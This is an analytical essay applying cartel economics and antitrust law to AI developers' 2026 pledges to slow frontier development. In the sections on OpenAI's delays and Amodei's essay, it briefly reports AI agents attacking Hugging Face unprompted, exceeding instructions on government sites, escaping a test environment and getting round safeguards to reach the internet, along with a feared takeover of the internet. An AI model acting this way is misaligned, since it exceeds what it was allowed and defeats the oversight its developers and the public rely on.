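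The low figures for cheating need careful interpretation. Only 13 of the 81 cartels broke up for a known reason before the authorities intervened or a member confessed, and cheating ended six of those. In the older samples that Levenstein and Suslow surveyed, cheating and disagreement are a single category, which accounts for 24% to 59% of breakdowns. The evidence that cheating seldom destroys a cartel therefore comes mainly from the case studies, which have enough detail to distinguish secret price cuts from open quarrels. But in one of them, a 1965 book discussed in the survey, MacAvoy concluded that American railway cartels failed because they could not prevent cheating.

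A single label such as "war" can also leave out how a cartel ended. When war stopped German bromine producers from exporting, they could no longer punish the American company Dow Chemical for breaking their agreement, so Dow began selling in the regions it had left to them.

Confessions raise the same problem. Rhône-Poulenc, already facing charges over vitamins, told the authorities about a cartel in methionine, an animal-feed additive, but not about one in methylglucamine, whose two members controlled the entire world market. Levenstein and Suslow point out that the methionine cartel no longer had much effect on prices, because Monsanto had refused to join it and was expanding.

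### Disagreement over terms

Shell confessed to its part in a European wax cartel in March 2005, a month after a meeting at which the members failed to agree on prices. A count of why cartels ended would list this one under confession, although the members had already fallen out.

Cartels often fix each member's share when they form, and a firm that later wants to grow may resent its share. *The Discontent Cartel Member and Cartel Collapse* argues that Readymix, a member of the German cement cartel of 1991 to 2002, wanted more than its allotted share and systematically broke the cartel agreement until the cartel collapsed.

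Readymix cheated, but like the small firm in an earlier example, it might have kept to the arrangement if its rivals had given it a larger share. Rivals that treat every deviation as a failure of deterrence may retaliate more harshly and overlook this cheaper solution.

In some price wars, firms are also bargaining over the terms of their cartel. When Løgstør, a maker of insulated pipes, refused the terms that industry leader ABB proposed, prices in major markets fell by 20%, but the producers kept meeting.

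Nearly all of the 81 cartels relied on the threat of retaliation, but Levenstein and Suslow found that only 19% had retaliated against a member. In their main estimate, the cartels that had retaliated were about four times as likely as the others to break down from within, a category that includes confessions. Retaliation may not have caused these breakdowns, because a serious dispute could lead to both. The data also record only whether a cartel ever retaliated, so a price war in its final months counts too. The estimate loses statistical significance in the smaller group of cartels with data on industry concentration.

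### Patience and financial distress

In the same study, cartels were about 3.4 times as likely to break down from within when at least one member was close to bankruptcy, meaning it earned too little to cover its interest payments. Such members were rare, so the estimate rests on few cases. Market interest rates had no detectable effect on breakdown.

The discount factor helps explain the difference. If firms meet once a year, a rise in the interest rate from 5% to 10% lowers the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.91, still far above the 0.57 needed in the 10/18/4 example. A firm with only a 50% chance of surviving the year has a discount factor of 0.48 even at a 5% interest rate. Fershtman and Pakes, whose model Levenstein and Suslow cite, show that healthier rivals may prefer to start a price war and drive such a firm out of the market rather than wait for it to deviate.

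In the larger American sample, by contrast, Levenstein and Suslow found that cartels were more likely to break up when market interest rates, adjusted for inflation, were high. That sample covers half a century and larger economic swings, so it may reveal an effect that the smaller one could not. But it does not record why each cartel broke up, and high rates may have coincided with other trouble.

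How long a cartel lasts may depend on managers' temperament as well as their firms' finances. Cartels with overconfident managers tend to last longer, and firms engage in less cartel activity after replacing an overconfident chief executive.

### The Sugar Institute

American sugar refiners ran a trade association called the Sugar Institute from 1928 until 1936, when the Supreme Court condemned its practices. *Rules, Communication, and Collusion* (Genesove and Mullin, 2001) uses detailed notes from its weekly meetings to study how the refiners kept their arrangement going.

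The refiners agreed on common business practices rather than on prices or output. A seller can give a customer a discount without changing its posted price, for example by paying for storage or allowing more time to pay. Uniform terms made these hidden discounts easier to recognize, so a refiner that wanted to undercut the others had to do it more openly. This let the others detect price cuts sooner and raised prices.

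No set of rules could cover everything. Refiners found new ways to favour their customers, and the Institute added restrictions in response. At the weekly meetings, the refiners also clarified vague points in the original agreement and adapted it when demand changed. Their decisions gradually became principles that guided later cases, much as court rulings do.

A refiner accused of cheating could defend itself at these meetings. Genesove and Mullin, whom Levenstein and Suslow quote, write that the Institute "served as a court" where a firm could establish its innocence by facts or by logic. The firm might show, for instance, that it had never given the supposed discount, or that the rule did not apply to the sale. Refiners also used the meetings to explain their own decisions, so that others would not mistake an innocent change for cheating.

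Some refiners cheated anyway, but outside the South the others either ignored a violation or matched it, and did not return to full competition. This is almost the opposite of Green and Porter's model, in which nobody cheats in equilibrium, yet weak demand still sets off price wars.

Genesove and Mullin attribute this mild response partly to the refiners' contracts with their selling agents. Independent agents also complicated enforcement, since an agent might offer a discount the refiner had not approved. Cost is another reason. Levenstein and Suslow argue that successful cartels would rather pay to make cheating visible than fight the expensive price wars that theory prescribes.

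Small violations also need only small penalties. Suppose that in the 10/18/4 example a refiner secretly offers free storage, which earns it an extra 0.5 for one round. Its rivals then make the same offer, and everyone's profit falls from 10 to 9.8 while the offers last. At a discount factor of 0.9, four rounds of matching cost the cheat about 0.6, more than it gained. Permanent competition would cost every refiner 54, including those that didn't cheat.

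Other industries responded in similar ways. American steel makers in the 1930s competed briefly and mildly when demand fell unexpectedly. Bromine producers usually negotiated a payment from the firm that had broken the agreement.

### What talking adds

Retaliation can deter only conduct that firms recognize as a violation. The refiners could meet to decide whether free storage counted as a price cut, and so avoid the kind of dispute AI developers might have over a limited preview.

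Communication also helps firms tell cheating from bad luck. About 80% of the 81 cartels in Levenstein and Suslow's study exchanged data on sales, output or prices. Pipe makers had their auditors certify annual sales. Cartonboard makers sent their figures to a company in Zurich, which returned only combined totals. In an experiment by Feinberg and Snyder that Levenstein and Suslow describe, falls in demand undermined collusion when participants could not observe them, but did little harm when they could.

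In *The Sugar Institute Learns to Organize Information Exchange*, Genesove and Mullin criticize economic models that treat a trade association as a neutral channel for verifiable information. In practice, firms have to decide how the exchange will work. For example, sharing only combined totals protects each firm's secrets but makes it harder to identify a firm that is cheating.

Talking also lets firms adjust their terms. In the vitamin A cartel, a producer that ended the year well over its sales quota had to buy vitamins from those that had sold too little. The members did not need to decide whether it had cheated or been lucky, because it owed the same compensation either way. A third of the 81 cartels had a scheme of this kind, and their estimated risk of breaking down from within was 86% lower. Part of the difference may come from trust, since firms that distrust each other would struggle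 to agree on such a scheme.

Cooper and Kühn's experiment suggests that talking has a direct effect on collusion, although participants who could choose only from a set list of messages made no credible threats. Firms that communicate only through press releases and price changes may have similar difficulty making credible threats.

### Cartels that authorities caught

The longer a cartel lasts, the more time the authorities have to find it. Suppose that half of all cartels would last two years if left alone and half would last ten, and that the authorities have a 10% chance each year of catching any cartel still operating. They would catch 19% of the short-lived cartels and 65% of the durable ones. Durable cartels would then make up 77% of those caught but only half of those formed.

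The same example shows why recorded lifetimes can also be too short. Left alone, these cartels would last six years on average, but those caught by the authorities would last an average of only 3.9 years because prosecution ended them early. Recorded lifetimes may also leave out a cartel's first years if authorities can't prove when it began. The average lifetime of prosecuted cartels is therefore a poor estimate of how long restraint lasts without enforcement, and it is unclear whether that estimate is too high or too low.

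Stricter enforcement can raise the average recorded duration of cartels. Harrington and Chang, whose model Levenstein and Suslow discuss, predict that the least stable cartels collapse first when the risk of detection increases, leaving mostly durable ones to catch. The 81 cartels fit this prediction, since those that ended after 1998 had lasted longer than those that ended between 1995 and 1998.

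Sample selection also distorts the apparent causes of cartel breakdown. Authorities will appear to have ended most cartels in any sample drawn from their own prosecutions. Case studies have a different bias, because researchers need good records and successful cartels are more likely to leave them. Firms that could not control cheating may never have formed a cartel, or may have given up before leaving any trace. Cheating could therefore often prevent mutual restraint while ending few of the cartels that economists can study.

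### Firms that cannot talk freely

*Tacit Collusion in Oligopoly* (Green, Marshall and Marx, 2013) distinguishes agreeing on terms from keeping to them, as Oxera does. Firms may need no further contact once they have agreed, but if they never talk, they have to arrive at the same terms independently.

Canadian investigators found that petrol retailers had phoned one another to agree on prices and the timing of increases, and some pleaded guilty. Petrol stations should find it unusually easy to coordinate without talking, because they post their prices on large signs and can match a rival within minutes. Green and colleagues note that the retailers might already have kept prices somewhat above the competitive level without the calls. The retailers evidently thought the calls were still worth the legal risk.

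Some causes of breakdown should matter just as much when firms cannot talk. A firm near bankruptcy has little reason to wait for future profits, and an outsider can take customers from firms that don't communicate as easily as from a cartel. Disagreement over terms is probably more dangerous without meetings, because a dissatisfied firm cannot ask for a larger share. It may take one instead, and its rivals may not understand why.

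The low share of breakdowns caused by cheating is much less likely to carry over to firms without the meetings, shared data and compensation schemes that cartels used to control cheating. Levenstein and Suslow found no detectable link between the number of firms in a cartel and its risk of breaking up, although membership ranged from two to 35. That result may not carry over either. Large cartels often relied on a trade association, and in the laboratory markets of Huck and colleagues, groups of four or five never colluded.

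Firms that don't communicate can still copy the sugar refiners' habit of matching a small violation and going no further, if they can see the violation. They could also use definitions that a regulator or standards body publishes, so they wouldn't need to meet privately to agree on what counts as a release or a price cut. But a rival could exploit any gap in a public standard until its next revision, whereas the refiners could revise their rules every week.

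## How far AI developers' restraint in 2026 met the conditions

Most of AI developers' public discussion of a slowdown in 2026 took place in essays, interviews and social media posts, whereas the sugar refiners could settle a disputed term at their next weekly meeting. By the end of November, the heads of four leading developers had endorsed a slower pace, and two of the companies had delayed some of their own work. Neither is known to have made its delay depend on what a rival did.

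### From conditional remarks to a common position

At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said they would favour a pause if all their competitors paused too. Their remarks later prompted Fudenberg and Koh's stopping model. By late June, Anthropic had put a similar condition for pausing in writing. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes an essay in which the company said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers "also did so in a verifiable manner".

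Two developers can sincerely promise to slow down if the other does and still keep racing, because each is waiting for evidence that the other is slowing down. Felstead recalls that in 2023, tens of thousands of people signed an open letter asking all developers to pause large training runs for six months. No developer paused, and Felstead argues that none could be confident the others would follow.

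In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wanted Washington to work with other countries on ways of controlling how fast automated AI development proceeds. They did not ask their employers to slow down, and wrote that each company was under "intense competitive pressure" not to do so alone. One signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, hoped the statement would create common knowledge that developers might need ways to coordinate. Such knowledge matters in an assurance problem, where a firm that wants to stop also has to know that its rivals want to.

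On 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test that did not call for an attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

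The essay set out three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination between companies would need government support.

According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), the essay appeared at 10 a.m. in Washington. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) endorsed it an hour later, Sam Altman of OpenAI at 12:30 p.m., and Hassabis at 7 p.m. Hassabis added that the details needed working through, and Berkowitz noted that the companies still had to agree on what oversight and "slow" meant.

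### What the developers delayed

OpenAI had begun to delay work before these statements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company announced on 7 August that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, an upcoming model. Its Preparedness Framework therefore required it to slow development until it had suitable safeguards.

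On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited both Astra and the Hugging Face attack as reasons to strengthen the company's safeguards. 刘 (2026), in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks and then resumed some of it. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its largest planned run was still "on hold". OpenAI also stopped some internal uses of models that could run code or reach the internet.

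Later reports made this pause sound broader. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, describes it as a halt to the development of OpenAI's models and dates it to July. OpenAI itself said it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". Altman said the company still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones. By 11 September, less than five weeks after announcing the slowdown on Astra, OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra.

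A second pause followed in late September. OpenAI's statement, as Condon quotes it, was that training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Accounts of the cause differ:

- Condon links the timing to OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites.
- Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, points to agents that had escaped from a secure test environment the previous weekend.
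- Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, writes that an internal model had got around safeguards to reach the internet, which fits Kahn's account.

On 28 September, OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI wanted to balance that against the risk of unauthorized behaviour. By November the company had moved on to GPT-6.2.

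Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's essay. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model until at least January 2027. Lotz reports that Amodei called the decision proactive and said no security incident had prompted it. Anthropic would also try waiting 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making future models more capable.

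### Words, delays and reciprocated restraint

All four companies expressed support, and two of them delayed work. Mutual restraint would also require each firm to hold back on condition that the others did. OpenAI tied the end of its September pause to its own safeguards. Anthropic's delay runs until a set date and depends on its own safety and security work. Neither company is known to have said that it would keep holding back only if the other did.

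A developer whose agents have just attacked outsiders has good reason to pause even if its rivals don't, because another attack could bring lawsuits, drive away customers and provoke regulation. OpenAI's pauses are therefore weak evidence that it expected anyone to reciprocate. Anthropic's delay came two months after OpenAI's second pause and might have been a response to it, but both companies had released models in between.

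The delays could still help mutual restraint form by showing rivals that a developer is willing to slow down. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 10% chance that OpenAI is willing to stop. If a willing developer would announce such a delay 60% of the time and an unwilling one 20% of the time, the announcement raises the rival's estimate to 25%. In Fudenberg and Koh's main stopping example, that is enough trust for a firm to stop first. If unwilling developers would announce a delay half the time, the estimate rises only to about 12%, which is enough for the firms to stop together but not for either to stop first.

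A developer unwilling to pause for safety could have had other reasons to pause, and outsiders would struggle to tell the difference. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman discussed a voluntary pause with OpenAI's staff when the company was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Some online commenters cited by 刘 suspected that developers could use safety to explain disappointing training runs.

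But the August pause came when OpenAI was under financial pressure. 刘 reports that its revenue had grown by 18% in the second quarter, to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss had risen to $12.3 billion. Anthropic had taken in more than $11.5 billion, and some of OpenAI's investors were disappointed. OpenAI also estimated that its new monitoring would add about 20% to the computing power the monitored work required. The financial pressure and the extra computing make the pause a somewhat stronger signal than a supportive post on social media.

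### Why an agreed pause may be illegal

Separate delays carry little antitrust risk, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and a company that slows down alone has not agreed to anything. Felstead explains that American courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs benefits to competition against harms. Courts condemn a few kinds as illegal per se, without considering any justification. Agreements to limit output are a standard example, and a joint pause could look like one, because competitors would be promising one another not to develop or release products.

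Safety might not be an adequate defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineering association argued that competitive bidding would lower the quality of engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Courts assume that Congress has already decided in favour of competition, so firms cannot argue that competition itself is too dangerous for their industry.

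The legal risk of a pause depends on its design. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers also stop work on similar models until the developers have investigated and reduced the danger. The legal risk is low if each company decides for itself whether to stop, but a formal agreement between them might be illegal per se. Separate contracts between each company and the same auditor would be easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still delay another's product.

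The law therefore discourages the measures that help restraint last. Firms are more likely to keep to a pause, and to trust their rivals to do the same, if they make commitments, notify one another, verify compliance and punish violations. But each of these measures would also help a plaintiff prove that the firms had an agreement.

Companies might avoid an agreement even if they expected to win in court. According to Felstead, if they were wrong they could face years of litigation, triple damages, class actions, and lawsuits by state attorneys general, whom a sympathetic federal government could not restrain.

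The case that a pause can be lawful relies on AI being different from engineering services. AI could cause catastrophic harm, mostly to people who never bought anything from the developers, so Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards a monitored pause triggered by a failed evaluation. The distinction is incomplete, because an unsafe bridge also endangers people who did not hire the engineer. But a bridge seldom threatens people in every country at once, and its buyers can insist on an inspection before anyone uses it.

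### What the subscribers allege

On 18 September, six days after the chief executives' statements, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers across the United States. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow development and that this would make subscriptions less valuable. They date most of the coordination to 12 September but cite the July letter as evidence that it began earlier.

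The plaintiffs have a serious argument. Within nine hours, four companies that compete for the same customers endorsed the same plan to improve their products more slowly. People who pay for a monthly AI subscription are partly paying for the next improvement. An agreement isn't legal just because it was made in public, and a worthy purpose may not make it legal either.

They also leave each company free to slow its own work, and all of them free to ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. The plaintiffs object to replacing "individual accountability" with "collective restraint". If every developer follows a common pace, none can win customers by being faster or more careful, and a standard that the companies write privately may protect their profits better than it protects the public. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, argues that leaving AI safety to such private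 agreements could cause humans to lose control of AI.

The weakest part of the plaintiffs' case is the claim that the companies agreed to mutual restraint, and the companies' best defence is to deny it. Amodei proposed coordination as a later step and made commitments only for Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing models, and their delays had different causes, dates and terms. As Oxera notes, US antitrust law typically does not prohibit tacit coordination, so public statements followed by separate decisions may not be enough to establish an illegal agreement.

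Individual accountability also has limits. Customers can reward a developer for a model that does not delete their files, but they have less reason to pay extra for one that is less likely to attack strangers. Competition might therefore produce too little safety work even if every customer were well informed. This is a stronger argument for regulation, which the plaintiffs do not oppose, than for a private agreement.

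Even an unsuccessful lawsuit could weaken restraint. Company lawyers may now advise executives not to answer a rival's proposal in public, or not to discuss dates and measurements with the rival. Developers would then find it harder to learn what the others meant by slowing down.

### Proposals for government clearance

Amodei asked the US government to mediate between the companies or issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", in a passage Huamani quotes. Altman welcomed federal safety rules but did not think OpenAI had to wait for an exemption before starting. OpenAI can strengthen its own safeguards without an exemption, but a promise to match a rival's pace would be riskier.

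A waiver for conversations between developers could let them agree on definitions, but it would leave open whether they could lawfully promise to follow them. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened a joint inquiry into collaboration between competitors, and Felstead proposes that new guidance from the two agencies explain when a safety pause would fall under the rule of reason. Such guidance would reassure companies about federal enforcement but would not stop customers or states from suing.

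A law that required developers to stop at specified danger levels would solve more of the problem, because developers that obey a law are not conspiring with each other. Felstead thought in June that Congress was unlikely to pass one soon. Senator Josh Hawley has since said that "there is no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an antitrust exemption, since they could use it to collude and stifle competition. A mandatory rule would avoid part of his objection, because the companies would not choose the limits themselves.

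### The charge of regulatory capture

On 12 September, David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they did not, their plan was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to turn regulation to their own advantage.

Anthropic had a lot to gain from well-timed rules. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was winning the AI race and preparing to go public when Amodei proposed slowing it. Limiting every developer's pace helps whoever is ahead when the limit takes effect. Safety rules can also burden small competitors more. Compliance costing $100 million a year would take about 0.15% of Anthropic's reported annualized revenue of $65 billion, but 20% of the revenue of a developer earning $500 million. Berkowitz suggests that endorsing a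 slowdown may have been the industry's only way to avoid a harsher crackdown, such as the ban on the most advanced AI that Senator Bernie Sanders wants.

Anthropic has since done part of what Sacks demanded by delaying its own pretraining without a law requiring it. Amodei's proposals also lack some protections that an industry seeking regulatory capture would want. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his view that states should remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas and that companies should stay liable for harm even if they comply with regulation. These concessions are easier to make in an essay than to defend while Congress is drafting a bill, so Anthropic's lobbying will be better evidence of its motives.

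A rule can benefit the company that proposed it and still reduce danger. Karpf accepts that commercial competition can cause a race to the bottom, but asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Congress could address that concern by giving an independent agency the power to set limits, publishing the reasons for them, and exempting small developers whose systems pose little danger.

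Anthropic claims that it can pull rivals towards better safety practices by leading the field, but Mowshowitz makes the separate complaint that staying ahead also pushes those rivals to develop faster. Amodei concedes that it does, and that a company in second place can still influence others, though less powerfully. If Anthropic could have most of that influence without leading, it could slow down more with little harm to its strategy.

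### Different measures and different moments to stop

Even with legal permission, the developers would have to agree on what to slow down, how to measure progress and when to act. OpenAI and Anthropic differ on all three.

OpenAI's August pause covered reinforcement learning, whereas Anthropic has delayed pretraining. According to Lorica, Anthropic had warned that limits on pretraining alone would encourage more reinforcement learning. OpenAI could now make the same objection to Anthropic's delay. Each company could believe that it had slowed down while its rival carried on.

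The companies also propose different kinds of limits. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". Amodei focuses more on how fast AI improves and how soon a new model helps to build its successor. Pachocki's proposal for common limits on loss and other measurements is closer to a series of checkpoints.

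Suppose the best models score 150 on some measure of capability. A ceiling of 190 would let a developer gain 40 points in six months and then require it to stop. A speed limit of 10 points a year would spread the same progress over four years but never require it to stop. A developer racing towards the ceiling would follow the first rule but break the second. If its rival retaliated, the developer would see the retaliation as unprovoked.

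OpenAI's delays followed warning signs in its own models: possible critical hacking ability, unauthorized actions, and a release that fell short of its standard. Anthropic says it acted before any incident. If a rule requires developers to stop only after an incident, those that monitor their models badly will find fewer reasons to stop. A precautionary rule avoids this problem but requires developers to agree on a danger that none of them has yet observed.

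The proposals are compatible, since developers could together adopt a ceiling, a speed limit and a list of incidents that trigger a pause, covering both stages of training. But two essays published on the same day made separate proposals, which is good evidence that the chief executives' shared position in September did not include agreed terms.

### The conditions one by one

The last column of the table gives a verdict on each condition, followed by how much confidence the evidence supports.

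| Condition | Evidence that developers met it | Evidence that they did not | Verdict (confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long horizon | OpenAI and Anthropic have each lost the lead and regained it. Anthropic has spending commitments through 2036. | Amodei fears far more dangerous systems within 6 to 12 months. AI that builds its successors could make a lead permanent. | Uncertain (low) |
| Monitoring | Releases are public. OpenAI discloses some incidents, and Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. | Outsiders know about training pauses mainly from company statements. Accounts of the cause of OpenAI's September pause differ. | Not met for training (high) |
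| Retaliation | A developer could restart delayed work if a rival raced. | Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic tied its delay to a rival's conduct. | No sign that it supported restraint (medium) |
| Product cycle | Leads last weeks, so a deviator may gain little before rivals catch up. | New models increasingly help to build the next ones, which could leave rivals less time to respond. | Mixed (low) |
| Indirect competition | No developer is known to have used an affiliate to evade a slowdown. | Google and SpaceXAI rent computing power to Anthropic, so they can profit from its progress while slowing their own. | Unresolved (medium) |
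| Outsiders | Chinese models trail American ones by seven months on average. The two governments have agreed to share information on AI dangers. | Berkowitz sees no similar move to slow down in China, and Trump rejects "putting on brakes". | Not met for a long slowdown (medium) |
| Agreed terms | Leaders of all four companies endorsed a slower pace. | OpenAI and Anthropic differ on which training to slow, how to measure progress and when to act. | Not met (high) |

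The verdicts on monitoring and agreed terms are the most reliable because they are based on what the companies have done and published. The verdict on retaliation is less certain because a developer could plan to retaliate without announcing it, especially after the lawsuit. The horizon and the product cycle depend on how much a better model speeds up work on the next one. The developers have private evidence about this, but even they may not know whether the effect will last.

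Developers outside a slowdown matter more the longer it lasts. Amodei accepts that the American lead limits how far companies in democracies can slow down. A two-week wait uses up little of that lead, but a year-long stop could exhaust it.

### What legislation could repair

In November, Amodei outlined legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing. Parts of this plan directly address the weaknesses in the table.

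**Monitoring.** Embedded evaluators would have access similar to that of employees and could examine training as well as finished models. Amodei compares them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. A White House accord recommends similar steps for the whole industry. A legal requirement would also cover developers that declined to volunteer, and it could set a deadline for reporting violations. If only a regulator received the reports, rivals would not know that anyone had deviated, so the regulator would have to act.

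If a developer had to wait before using a stronger model to help build the next one, evaluators and rivals would have time to react before the developer's lead grew. Suppose each generation takes 60 days, the developer needs the latest model to start on the next, and no useful work continues during the wait. A 14-day wait would then reduce the number of generations from about 6.1 to 4.9 a year, and a 90-day wait to 2.4. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models. The rule would also depend on monitoring how developers use their models internally.

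**Retaliation.** A regulator that could block training would not need to endanger the public by joining a race. In the earlier example with a discount factor of 0.8 and a prize of 100, suppose a deviation raises a firm's chance of winning by 30 percentage points. The firm gains 8 in immediate profit and 30 from the better chance at the prize, for a total of 38, while retaliation costs it only 24. A regulator that blocked training in time would cancel the 30 but not the 8. If the regulator had at least a 47% chance of doing so, the firm's expected gain would be no more than about 24 (8 + 0.53 × 30), and the same retaliation would be enough to deter it.

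The regulator would also have to be willing to use its power. Companies would have little to fear from a regulator whose government wanted them to move as fast as possible. A law requiring the regulator to act when a model crossed a defined threshold would be more credible than one leaving the decision to officials, but it could force an unnecessary stop if the threshold was wrong.

**Agreed terms.** Congress could define the measurements and thresholds so rivals would not have to negotiate them privately. Amodei's plan to let states go further than federal law could strengthen protection, but different state definitions might revive disputes over what counts as a violation. States could avoid this by using the federal measurements with stricter thresholds.

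**Horizon.** No law can remove the value of being first, but a speed limit could make a lead less likely to grow. Liability would also make pacing more attractive to developers by making them count more of the harm they might cause to others. Its effect is limited for the largest disasters, because a company worth $1 trillion cannot pay for $10 trillion of damage. Amodei and Mowshowitz both want to keep liability but think it is not enough without regulation.

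**Indirect competition.** None of Amodei's five headings mentions the suppliers and investors that profit from a race. A rule covering every training run above a certain size, whoever paid for it and wherever it ran, would stop a developer from moving restricted work to an affiliate, but Google could still earn money when Anthropic grew within the rules.

**Outsiders.** National rules would bind new American firms as well as the current leaders, but foreign developers could ignore them. Amodei therefore wants to keep restricting exports of AI technology while seeking cooperation with China, and he supports three further bills intended to slow Chinese development. Such restrictions might lengthen the American lead, leaving more time for a slowdown. They could also make China less willing to accept the inspections that American companies would need before they could trust a longer joint pause.
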